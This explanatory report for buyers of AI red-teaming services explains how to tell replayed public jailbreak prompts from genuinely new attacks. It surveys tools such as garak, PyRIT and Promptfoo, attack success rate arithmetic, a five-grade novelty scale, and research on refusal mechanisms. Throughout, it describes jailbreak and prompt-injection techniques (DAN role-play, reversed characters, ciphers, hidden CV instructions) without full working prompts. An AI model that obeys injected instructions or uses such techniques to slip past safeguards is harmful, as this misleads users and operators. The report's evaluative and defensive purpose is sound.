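# Telling recycled jailbreaks from new attacks in AI red-team reports

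## Jailbreaks, red-team vendors and what they report

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. Companies that offer customers a chatbot, or give an AI assistant access to email and files, often hire an outside vendor to do this and report which attacks worked. But many attack prompts have been public for months or years, so a vendor can fill a long report without discovering a new attack.

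### Why a model refuses, and how people get round it

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, first learns by predicting the next token, or fragment of text, in a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet. This gives it many abilities, including some that its developer does not want the public to use. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes two further stages of training in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Developers first train the model on a small, high-quality set of ideal answers. They then have people compare outputs, train a second model to predict which ones people prefer, and reward the first model for producing those. The model learns to refuse requests largely through this training. A company that deploys the model can add its own written instructions, called the system prompt, and filters that screen inputs and outputs.

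The training mostly leaves the underlying ability in place. Refusal is a learned tendency on top of it, and the tendency has gaps.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, the documentation for Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, an automated testing tool, describes a model that refuses to say how to loot a bank but may answer if the user flips the characters of the question. According to NIST, such tricks work because the safety training doesn't cover the altered text, but the model can still decode it. Other jailbreaks, such as role-play, exploit a conflict between following the user's instructions and refusing harmful ones.

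Prompt injection hides instructions in data an AI system reads, such as an email, to turn the system against its user's or operator's intent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so. The user here, the recruiter, is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. According to David C, the model is vulnerable because it receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's text as one run of tokens and has no built-in boundary between them.

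Report headings do not always reflect that difference. NIST calls the CV case "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks that users type in themselves, so a jailbreak can be listed as either a jailbreak or a prompt injection. A buyer can tell the two apart more reliably by checking whether the user or a third party wrote the malicious text than by reading the heading.

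### What the vendor sells

The AI red-teaming market ranges from consulting engagements to automated testing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. In an engagement, people probe the system by hand, follow up on odd answers and record which attacks worked. A platform sends prompts in bulk and scores the replies automatically. Many buyers use both, and Microsoft's red team also recommends combining automated tools for scale with human involvement.

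CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target. Most of the testing tools send a fixed series of prompts through a fixed pipeline, though some use a second AI system as the attacker. More than half used an AI model to score the answers. None had explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the machine scores were. A buyer who accepts a tool's count without checking it may therefore be relying on machine scores of undocumented reliability.

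Skilled people still find weaknesses that stock prompts miss. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere ran an online attack competition with over 500 participants. The participants succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. Testing on that scale is expensive, and testers differ in ability. Using human testers also doesn't guarantee original attacks, because a consultant can paste prompts from a public list. Automated testing can go beyond such lists by searching for an attack that fits one particular target.

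### One finding, taken apart

A finding is one attack that, according to the vendor, succeeded against the buyer's system. The entry below is invented, based on Microsoft's bank example.

| Part of the finding | What the report shows |
|---|---|
| Harmful request | How to loot a bank |
| Technique | The request's characters in reverse order |
| System's answer | The full reply, which sets out a plan |
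| Judge's verdict | Success, as scored by an AI model |
| Number of tries | 20, of which 3 succeeded |

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a Microsoft Research paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), expresses the same structure in symbols. A transformation τ turns a base request P into the prompt the system receives, τ(P). The system L returns a response, L(τ(P)). A judge J compares that response with the original request and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. Any of these parts can go wrong, so the buyer needs to see all of them.

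The request in a reported "successful attack" may be harmless, and if the policy allows it, the system is working as intended when it answers. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had compiled as violations of AI companies' usage policies, and found among them a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests listed under political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

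An attack combines a harmful request with a technique for getting past the model's refusal. The technique matters most for judging novelty, because it can be reused with any number of requests. Testers could produce 400 findings by applying each of twenty techniques to twenty requests, or by applying one technique to 400 requests, in which case the report contains only one idea.

A red-team report should include the system's full answer, since the verdict rests on it. The scanner sold by 0din shows the prompt, the response, the result and the detector that judged it for each attempt. It labels an attempt "failed" when the detector flags the model's response as problematic, which means the attempt succeeded from the attacker's side.

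The judge that gives the verdict may be a person, a simple search for tell-tale words, or another AI model. Vendors know that their judges err. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes a report that lets the customer overrule a verdict and then recalculate the score.

The number of findings in a report also depends on how hits are grouped. DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* describes how DefectDojo, which tracks security findings, imports results from garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner. DefectDojo merges all hits that share a probe (garak's name for a packaged test), a target and a detector into one finding and counts the occurrences. Another vendor could list each hit separately and deliver a report many times as long from the same scan.

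### Attack success rate

Reports usually summarize all this as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that succeed under a stated judge and number of tries. In a sample run in garak's *Reading the results*, 3 of 20 outputs were unacceptable, so the rate was 15%.

An attack success rate depends on which attacks are included in the total. A sample summary in Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, the documentation of another testing tool, lists six attacks, of which three breached the system, two were blocked and one crashed with an error. The success rate is 50% if the crashed attack counts and 60% if it does not. Some buyers never see the total. According to garak's *Reporting*, the scanner writes one file covering the whole run and a separate "hit log" containing only the successes. The hit log alone is not enough to calculate a rate.

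The number of tries changes the figure far more. Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, so an attack that fails once may work on a later try. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For the 15% attack above, ten tries give 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. The prompt is the same and so is the system.

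*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of prompt injections against an AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as an email account. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had the same 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some attacks evidently failed repeatedly, so the formula for repeated attempts works for individual attacks but misleads when applied to an average. The average also gave equal weight to sending a stranger an innocuous email and running a malicious script on the user's computer.

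The number of tries has also skewed comparisons in published research. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival 31% against the same model. The first score counted the best of 392 answers per request, while the second was based on a single answer. They then tested Llama 2, an older Meta model, on Chu and colleagues' 160 requests without any jailbreak technique. With the model's randomness setting turned up and 50 tries per request, 83% of the plain requests got through at least once. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, and the 160 requests include the harmless ones described above, so the figures are not exactly comparable. But they are close enough to give a buyer reason to ask whether a vendor's technique contributed to its score or whether repeated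 tries alone could explain it.

Judge error distorts the rate in a way that is easy to underestimate. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, the rate it reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In a hypothetical but plausible case, a scanner makes 10,000 attempts, of which 100 truly succeed. The judge correctly flags 90 of those successes (90%) and wrongly flags 297 of the 9,900 failures (3%). The vendor has 387 findings, and more than three quarters of them are false. Real successes are rare against a well-defended system, so a long list of findings from an unchecked scanner may consist mostly of the judge's mistakes.

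### Replay and adaptive attack

Replay means sending existing prompts without adapting them to the system under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the attack in response to the system's defences or answers. The attacker may be a person who rewords a request after each refusal, or a program that generates variants, scores the replies and keeps the most successful variants.

Replaying known attacks and developing new ones can give very different results on the same system. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework for testing agents, to test an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest of the framework's stock attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. A buyer who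 had seen only the stock attacks' results would have thought the agent fairly safe. The model is two years old, and these results are a poor guide to current models.

CAISI calls its attacks "novel", a word that can blur the difference between adaptive and new. "Adaptive" describes how the attacker arrived at the prompt, while "new" means that nobody had published the technique before. Nasr and colleagues say they propose no fundamentally new attack, and that existing ideas suffice when an attacker applies them adaptively and carefully. One defence they broke repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on its task. Stock attacks against it and a similar defence succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search tailored to the target succeeded more than 95% of the time. One winning prompt from that search used new wording for a technique the paper describes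 as common, presenting the malicious task as a precondition for the user's own.

Conversely, a vendor might invent an unpublished technique, write a hundred prompts with it and send them unchanged to every client. The technique is new to each client, but the test is a replay. A buyer therefore can't conclude that the findings are original because the vendor uses adaptive testing, or that anyone studied the system because the prompts are proprietary.

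### Two reports with 400 findings

Suppose two vendors each deliver 400 findings on the same chatbot. One downloaded public lists of jailbreak prompts, ran them overnight and kept the ones that succeeded. The other found its attacks by working on the buyer's system throughout the engagement. All the prompts in both reports did get past the chatbot's safeguards. Each entry in either report gives the request, technique, answer, verdict and number of tries, and both covers may show the same attack success rate.

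Help Net Security reports that many buyers struggle to tell vendors that can test how a system behaves in real use from those that only run packaged jailbreak prompts. It also reports that OWASP, a software-security foundation, warns in a buyers' guide about vendors that pass off stock jailbreak libraries as original work. A standard finding records what the vendor sent and how the system responded, but it has no field for the attack's origin. The buyer has to find out elsewhere who wrote the prompt, when the technique first became public, and whether the vendor changed anything after seeing the system's answers.

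## What the common test suites contain

Vendors can download stock test suites for free. Four of the best-known open-source tools are NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, Promptfoo, and Giskard, whose maker also sells a commercial version. Their documentation lists the attacks they send and often cites the paper, website or repository behind each one, so a buyer can learn what a replay looks like before reading a vendor's report.

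### Harmful requests and techniques

Some of the public collections that feed these tools are lists of harmful requests. Several tools share one called HarmBench, which researchers at UC Berkeley, Google DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety created as a standard test for automated red teaming, according to Promptfoo's *Evaluating LLM safety with HarmBench*. It contains 400 harmful behaviours, ranging from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violations. AdvBench, published in 2023, a year before HarmBench, is another such list.

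An entry on such a list contains no trick. Microsoft's *Loading Built-in Datasets*, part of PyRIT's documentation, shows a few of the company's own test requests, including "How to cut down a stop sign?" If a chatbot answers a forbidden question put that plainly, its safeguards have a gap, but there was no refusal to get past. A vendor's report could list 400 HarmBench requests that the system answered outright and still contain no technique to judge as old or new.

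Other collections contain jailbreak techniques, often as templates with a slot for any request. Microsoft's PyRIT code has jailbreak templates in one folder and harm datasets in another.

### Where the jailbreak prompts came from

Many of the techniques began with hobbyists. For example, users told ChatGPT to play "DAN" (short for "do anything now"), a character supposedly free of all rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues traced how this and similar prompts spread in *Do Anything Now* (2023). They gathered prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets.

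The method relied heavily on users' own labels. The researchers took posts tagged as jailbreaks or bypasses from two of the Reddit forums, and every post from the third, which is devoted to jailbreaking. They found the Discord servers by searching a directory for "ChatGPT" and checking the 20 largest results for channels that collected prompts. This produced 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreaks. Three people independently classified a random sample of 400 and agreed almost perfectly, so the line between a jailbreak and an ordinary prompt is at least clear. The collection is only a sample of what circulated that year, because it covers the places the researchers chose to look.

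Of the jailbreaks, 509 came from websites, 469 from Discord, 425 from Reddit and two from the datasets. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 posted only one. But 28 accounts kept refining and sharing prompts for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 prompts across three Discord servers.

To find variants of the same prompt, Shen and colleagues counted how many single-character edits it would take to turn each prompt into every other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, then used an algorithm to find densely linked groups. This produced 131 groups of prompts, which the paper calls "communities". About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts. On average, one of these small groups lasted 42 days and was shared by two accounts, while a larger group lasted 208 days and was shared by 24 accounts across seven sources. The original DAN prompt and its close variants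 circulated for 276 days, from 8 January to 11 October 2023.

The eleven largest groups already covered a good range of techniques. Their prompts gave the model a persona, claimed it was running in a special developer mode, set the request in a fictional world, or asked for two characters who always give opposite answers. An attack that looks inventive to a buyer in 2026 may belong to one of these groups.

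A prompt can also circulate for months before an outsider can find it. Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because their creators feared detection and had asked others not to post them publicly.

The researchers tried 55 of the prompts, five from each of the eleven largest groups, on 390 forbidden questions. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By November 2023, however, OpenAI had made most of the 55 less effective.

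### What garak runs by default

garak still includes these prompts. Its reference documentation lists 14 probes built around individual community prompts, such as DAN 6.0 and DAN 11.0. All 14 are off by default and are in tier 9, the lowest. garak's developers use that tier for probes that are duplicated, deprecated, fluctuating or non-adversarial, and they consider these probes fine to ignore for now.

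Old prompts get into garak's default run in other ways. One probe sends a subset of a library of about 700 known jailbreaks, for which the documentation links to Shen and colleagues' paper. Another splits DAN 11.0 into pieces and tries various combinations of them. A garak run with standard settings therefore still sends prompts from 2023.

The tiers indicate how seriously to take a failure. In tier 1, a low pass rate may be a problem in itself, and the developers advise alerting the security team. Tier 2 is for comparison with other models, and tier 3 matters only for some uses. The library of 700 jailbreaks is in tier 1, even though the individual DAN prompts are in tier 9. A tier 1 label gives no information about the attack's age.

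NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* documents NeMo Auditor, the company's service for running garak. A full run with the default configuration makes about 79,070 requests to the model, but it uses only about 26,000 prompts because it requests three answers to each. The prompts include requests in Morse code and other encodings, requests rephrased in the past tense, and instructions hidden in CVs. Some of the tests are unrelated to jailbreaks. One group checks whether the model recommends software packages that don't exist, and another checks whether it can complete newspaper articles from memory. A buyer with a long garak report should separate out these results before considering which attacks are new.

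The default run also includes three attack algorithms published in 2023. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses a model's internal gradients to search for a string of characters that makes it comply. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) generates many versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. AutoDAN recombines and mutates jailbreak prompts over several rounds. The names can mislead because all three are adaptive attacks only when a tester runs them live against the target.

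By default, garak doesn't run adaptive attack algorithms such as TAP live. NVIDIA's table of probes marks the cached version of each algorithm as a default and the live version as optional. A cached probe saves time by replaying prompts from an earlier search against another system, instead of running a new search against the buyer's system. A finding credited to TAP may therefore come from a replay, so the buyer should ask which system the search ran against.

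One default probe, which tries to draw out toxic language, does write its attacks during the test.

### Promptfoo's datasets, templates and attacker models

In Promptfoo, plugins supply the harmful input and strategies determine how to deliver it. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, most of which use a language model to write test cases. Eleven are dataset plugins, which draw on collections that researchers or hobbyists have already compiled.

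The HarmBench plugin, one of the eleven, takes five of the 400 behaviours unless the user asks for more. Promptfoo's *HarmBench Plugin* warns that this fixed list can't replace tests that a model continually generates. But it also says that Promptfoo's own generator of harmful requests partly follows HarmBench's classification, so even the new requests are partly shaped by the public list.

Another dataset plugin, described in Promptfoo's *Pliny prompt injections for LLMs*, picks jailbreak prompts at random from a public repository called L1B3RT4S. Promptfoo says the plugin fetches the prompts "dynamically", which only means that it downloads them when the test runs. Two scans a few months apart may send different prompts, but all of them will already have been public.

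Promptfoo's *Jailbreak Templates Strategy* covers 67 fixed templates "from 2022-2023 era attacks", including DAN. Promptfoo used to call this strategy "prompt-injection", and the old name still works in its settings, so a buyer may find DAN labelled as prompt injection. By default, the tool applies one template to each request, but users can raise the number.

Other static strategies put the request into Pig Latin, Base64 or some other code. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* describes static strategies as easy to detect and "often patched". The company's dynamic strategies are adaptive and use an attacker model, and it recommends three of them by default. A "retry" strategy reruns tests the system failed before, so the buyer may have already seen some of the findings.

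A Promptfoo scan can be almost entirely adaptive or a pure replay, depending on the settings. The configuration file is more informative than the tool's name because it lists the plugins and strategies the vendor chose.

### PyRIT and Giskard

In February 2025, Kim (2025) reported on PyRIT's site that the tool had twelve built-in datasets. By May 2026, Microsoft listed 65 dataset names. Thirteen begin with "airt", for Microsoft's AI red team. Many of the others come from published research, including HarmBench, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and three come from garak. PyRIT also supplies instructions for attacker models, which write new prompts during a test.

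PyRIT also draws on the *Do Anything Now* study, but the PyRIT dataset is called "forbidden_questions". The name suggests that it contains the 390 questions Shen and colleagues used to test the jailbreaks. GPT-4 wrote these questions, 30 for each of 13 prohibited areas. So garak uses the study for its techniques and PyRIT uses it for its requests, and a buyer can't tell from a citation of the paper which of the two a vendor sent.

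Eight of Promptfoo's eleven dataset plugins also have a counterpart in PyRIT's list, so a vendor that runs both tools and adds up the results may count the same request twice.

Giskard's commercial scanner has 54 probes, according to the figures in Giskard's *AI Vulnerability Categories*. Thirteen of them are listed under prompt injection, a category that includes jailbreaks. According to Giskard's *Prompt Injection (OWASP LLM 01)*, two of the thirteen draw on existing datasets, one of DAN prompts and variations and the other of prompt injections. The rest generate or transform prompts. They include TAP, several encodings, and probes that present the request as a maths problem, an academic citation or a memory of a grandmother. For four of the thirteen, Giskard links to the publication that describes the method.

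The main collections compare as follows.

| Collection | Date | Contents | Tools that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks | December 2022 to December 2023 | 1,405 prompts that carry techniques | garak (about 700 prompts) |
| Shen and colleagues' questions | 2023 | 390 harmful requests in 13 areas | PyRIT |
| AdvBench | 2023 | Harmful requests | PyRIT |
| HarmBench | 2024 | 400 harmful requests in seven categories | Promptfoo, PyRIT |
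| Promptfoo's templates | Attacks from 2022 and 2023 | 67 techniques | Promptfoo |
| L1B3RT4S | Whatever is online on the day of the test | Jailbreak prompts aimed at different AI companies' models | Promptfoo |

### The tools in 2024 and since

The tools differed more sharply in 2024. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) compared garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, a Meta suite that concentrates on computer code. They distinguished static attacks, which come from a predefined set of prompts even if a model helped to write it, from attacks that a model generates live. Garak used mainly static attacks, PyRIT relied on live generation, and Giskard used both, though its jailbreak set consisted of 35 fixed prompts.

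The researchers ran about 5,000 prompts against four models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Garak's 802 jailbreak prompts succeeded 39% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, and PyRIT's 310 succeeded 7% to 30% of the time. Each tool scored its own attacks, and the attacks had different aims, so these rates are weak evidence about whether fixed prompts work better than generated ones. The comparison provides good evidence of how reliable the tools' judges are. When Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 attacks by hand, they found that the judges could misclassify as many as 37% of attacks, with garak's the worst case and PyRIT's the most reliable overall. They left ambiguous answers out of the sample, so the judges may do worse on a real report.

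The split between fixed and generated attacks has since become less clear. garak's project page now advertises static, dynamic and adaptive probes. Giskard's release notes, *2.0.0 (2025-09-25)* (2025), announced a commercial scanner whose agents adapt their attacks over several turns. PyRIT, which had relied mostly on generated attacks, has added dozens of fixed datasets. All of these tools now offer both fixed and generated attacks, so the vendor's settings matter more than they did in 2024.

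### Commercial products and closed libraries

Some companies are open about what they reuse. NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor runs garak and identifies itself as garak in the requests it sends. Giskard names the public dataset behind one of its commercial probes. The security firm Praetorian publishes a scanner called Augustus, and the sample command in its documentation runs a probe named "dan.Dan_11_0", exactly the same name as a probe in garak's tier 9. A shared name doesn't prove that the prompts are identical, but a buyer can check by comparing them with garak's.

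Fixed prompts are also useful for repeat testing, because a buyer can't tell whether a system has improved if the test has changed too. NeuralTrust's *From Dataset* offers predefined attacks for customers who want exactly the same test each time, such as for a compliance audit.

Many vendors keep their attack libraries closed, so outsiders can't tell how old the prompts are, who wrote them or how many also appear in public collections. An advertised number of attacks doesn't help much, because anyone can put HarmBench's 400 requests into Promptfoo's 67 templates and announce a library of 26,800 attacks without writing anything new.

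Vendors may say that a competitor only replays public prompts. They may be right, but they have a commercial interest in saying so. Promptfoo's guide illustrates this conflict of interest, though it names no competitor. In it, Promptfoo estimates that most static strategies raise the attack success rate by 20–30%, and gives its highest-rated single-message strategy 70–90%. That strategy requires the company's cloud service, according to Promptfoo's *Meta-Agent Jailbreaks Strategy*. The estimates could be accurate, but they come from the seller. A rival's accusation is a reason to ask for the competitor's prompts, but it isn't evidence of what they contain.

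### New wording, old technique

Newly worded prompts can still use an old technique, as they did in the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. A vendor's claim that a model writes new prompts for every client therefore doesn't show that the attacks are new.

This is because the tool's developers typically describe a known technique to the attacker model, such as a fictional setting, and the model works the harmful request into that setting. If the target refuses, the model tries another story. The wording changes each time and may well improve, but the developers chose the technique before the test began. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* shows that all five of the tool's built-in strategies implement published jailbreak methods, including the ones in which a second model writes the prompts and adapts them turn by turn. Promptfoo likewise describes its "composite" strategy as a chain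 of techniques from research papers.

Best-of-N, which both Promptfoo and Giskard offer, repeatedly scrambles words and capitalises letters at random until a version gets past the model's safeguards. Hardly any of these prompts will have existed before, so a search for the exact text would usually find nothing, even though they all use the same published technique.

Some tools give the attacker model more freedom. Promptfoo's "meta-agent" strategy makes its own list of approaches and revises it based on the target's answers. In principle, such a system could discover something new, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *STAR* that most automated methods produce prompts with similar meanings and so miss many of a model's weaknesses. They are presenting a method meant to do better, so they have an interest in finding fault with the others. Their complaint is still plausible, because a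 program that keeps whatever has worked so far will tend to return to it.

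## Five grades of novelty in an attack

When a vendor calls an attack "new", the vendor may mean that nobody has written that exact prompt before, that the technique is unpublished, or only that the buyer hasn't seen it. The scale below separates these claims. It is a working tool for this report, not an industry standard.

The examples use an invented bookshop chatbot whose owner has configured it never to reveal how a novel ends. A publicly available prompt gets past this rule by asking the chatbot to play a retired librarian who answers every question.

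| Grade | Test for membership | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copied prompt | Apart from the request in it, the text matches a public prompt | The vendor pastes in the librarian prompt and adds a novel's title |
| 2. Reworded prompt | The text differs, but the technique is public and the vendor did not adapt it to the target | The librarian becomes a sea captain |
| 3. Known technique adapted to the target | The technique is public, and the vendor changed the attack because of the target's answers or defences | The chatbot refuses whenever it sees the word "ending", so the vendor has the captain say where each character finishes up |
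| 4. New combination of known techniques | Each technique is public, no public attack combines them, and each fails without the others | The chatbot refuses the captain and refuses questions in Morse code, but answers when a user asks the captain in Morse code |
| 5. New attack class | The attack exploits a weakness that no public technique exploits, and no known general fix would stop it | Every known attack uses role-play until a tester asks the question in Morse code |

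An attack's grade depends on its date. The tester in the last row is the first person to try a code of any kind. By the time of the fourth row, the Morse code attack is public, and a vendor who pastes in the tester's original text has a grade 1 attack.

A finding goes in the highest grade whose test it passes, so a new combination that the vendor also adapted to the target belongs in grade 4. If the vendor can't show what it changed and why, the buyer can't tell grade 3 from grade 2 and should record grade 2.

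The scale has no separate grade for an unpublished technique that exploits a known weakness, such as a homemade code in place of Morse. If a general fix for coded requests would stop the homemade code, it is a variant of a known technique and belongs in grade 2, or in grade 3 if the vendor designed it around the target's answers. This is a judgement call, and a vendor could reasonably ask the buyer to note that the code is original.

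A higher grade doesn't mean a more dangerous attack. A copied prompt that works is alarming because any customer could find it. Nasr and colleagues broke published defences by adapting old ideas to each target. Grade 3 ranks above grade 2 because the vendor had to learn something about the buyer's own system to make the attack work.

### Why a new combination has to pass a strict test

Existing jailbreaks usually combine techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted jailbreak conversations by technique and gave most of them more than one label. Its example of a combination is DAN, which uses both a fictional frame and instructions that put the model's goals in conflict.

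Unpublished combinations are also easy to produce. A list of 35 techniques yields 595 pairs and 6,545 groups of three, far more than anyone has written up. A vendor could have a program test them overnight and truthfully report hundreds of new combinations. Grade 4 therefore requires each part to fail without the others. If the sea captain prompt already works alone, putting its question in Morse code adds nothing, and the finding gets the same grade as the original prompt.

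A combination that passes this test can reveal a gap that tests of single techniques would miss. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that a model may resist two techniques separately but fail against both together because the combined prompt is further from anything in its safety training.

### Five yardsticks

A buyer and a vendor can agree on every fact about an attack and still disagree about whether it is new, because "new" can mean that the wording, the technique, the weakness it exploits or the fix it needs is new, or only that the buyer hasn't seen the attack before.

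Wording is the easiest to check and the least informative, since Best-of-N's random capital letters are enough to make a prompt new.

A buyer comparing techniques has to look past the wording at how each attack works. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) does this by splitting an injection into components: how the text breaks out of its surroundings, what extra authority it claims, what it asks for, and how the result gets back to the attacker. Two attacks that match on all of these have the same technique "shape", whatever their wording. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) gives a language model a list of known manipulation patterns and tells it to call a candidate novel only if the candidate doesn't reasonably match any of them. The verdict depends heavily on the list, since a short one will make many old techniques look new. Even published attacks may reuse an old technique.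 According to *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), researchers often present attacks as lightweight variants of a prompt or program.

The weakness is the reason an attack works. Role-play and a list of rules against apologising are different techniques, but both exploit a model's training to follow instructions.

The fix is the most practical measure of novelty for a buyer because it is what the system's owner has to change. An existing fix may miss an attack that looks familiar. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals. One, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half harmful. On Llama 3, it caught only 0.2% of the prompts from SAA, an attack that wraps a request in a template and adds a suffix. When the researchers replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with prompts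 built like SAA, MTK caught all the attacks. Swapping in 200 ordinary harmful prompts made no difference.

That repair lowered average detection of the other eleven types of attack from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, another open model, the same change lowered detection of SAA itself from 44% to 32%, and detection of the other types from 47% to about 10%. So a buyer can't assume that a fix for one published attack will work against the next, or that it leaves existing protection intact.

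Rewording can matter for the fix too. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a measure called union coverage, the share of requests that at least one variant of an attack gets through:

union coverage = requests that any variant gets through ÷ all requests tested

Suppose two wordings of the librarian prompt each succeed on 40 of 100 requests, with 20 requests in common. Together they succeed on 60. A patch tested against only one wording could leave open the 20 requests that only the other wording succeeds on. The second wording is a grade 2 attack, but the buyer still needs to see it.

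Finally, an attack can be new only to the buyer. A DAN prompt from 2023 may surprise a company that has never tested its chatbot. The company learns something useful from the result, even though the vendor has not discovered a new attack.

A homemade code used against the bookshop chatbot shows how far the five yardsticks can diverge.

| Yardstick | Is the homemade code new? |
|---|---|
| Wording | Yes, because no public prompt contains this text |
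| Technique | Yes if the technique is this particular code, no if it is putting requests into code |
| Weakness | No, because the model can read text that its safety training didn't cover, as with Morse code |
| Fix | Yes if the owner's filter looks for a list of known codes, no if the chatbot applies its rules to anything it can decode |
| New to the buyer | Yes, if nobody has tried it on this chatbot |

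A vendor and a buyer can honestly disagree about whether a variation on Morse code is an original attack. Experienced attackers often vary known techniques. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 used ciphers. Researchers had already published cipher attacks in 2023.

### The case that little is ever new

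*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. One is competing objectives, a conflict between refusal and the rest of a model's training. Role-play attacks such as DAN exploit this conflict. In another such attack, the user tells the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. Refusals rarely follow such openings in ordinary text, so the model tends to carry on and answer. When the researchers changed the phrase to "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers.

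Their other failure, mismatched generalization, occurs when a model's abilities reach further than its safety training, as with flipped characters or Base64.

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks that succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Both models are long out of date, so the rate is only of historical interest. The researchers called their attacks "new" even though the attacks exploited the same two failures as existing jailbreaks. They were evidently judging novelty by technique, although in their theory they classify attacks by weakness.

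The theory is better at explaining attacks than at showing that they are old. Mismatched generalization covers almost anything that safety training missed, so nearly any future jailbreak could fit it after the fact. Labeling a surprising attack as mismatched generalization would be of little use to the vendor who found it, and the buyer would still not know how to stop it.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, looked for a common cause inside the models. They ran 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions through each of three small open models and recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They took these at the end of the user's message, where the model settles whether to refuse, and calculated

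refusal feature = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless ones

The researchers then applied four attack methods to 400 HarmBench requests: GCG, AutoDAN, a set of human-written templates, and PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly refines a prompt. With all four, successful attacks shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal feature, making harmful requests look more like harmless ones. To test whether this shift caused the jailbreaks, they reset the refusal feature to its average value for the original requests and left the rest of the attack in place. Success rates fell sharply for all four methods.

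Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached a similar result with a wider range of jailbreaks. For each type, they measured the average change it made to a model's activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed successful jailbreaks of the same type and of other types. Whichever type's change they subtracted, no more than 14% of these jailbreaks still worked on average. Subtracting a random change of the same size left 57% to 71% working. Subtracting the change for a type that exploits one of Wei and colleagues' two failures also reduced the success of types that exploit the other.

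Both studies used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Ball and colleagues also left out Base64 and ROT13 (a simple letter-substitution code), and none of Yu and colleagues' four methods depends mainly on encoding the request. The evidence for a single mechanism therefore largely leaves out ciphers, which are one of the clearest cases of mismatched generalization and which red-teamers evidently still use.

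### The case for thousands of tactics

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, reached a very different count. They filtered two public collections of real conversations between users and chatbots down to 16,854 prompts that looked like jailbreaks. By reading about 200 of these, they identified 35 tactics, such as role-play and supplying the first sentence of the answer. They then had GPT-4 label the whole set and propose further tactics. GPT-4 recorded 105,438 uses of a tactic, which the researchers merged into 5,688 groups of similar tactics. The tactics they considered previously undocumented included putting a content warning in front of harmful text and disguising harm as humour.

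The count of 5,688 tactics depends on how finely GPT-4 divided the prompts and how readily the researchers merged the results. The average prompt contained about six tactics, and the labels don't show which of them got past the refusal, so some may have had no effect. The count also doesn't show whether each tactic would need its own fix, so it can't be treated as a count of attack classes.

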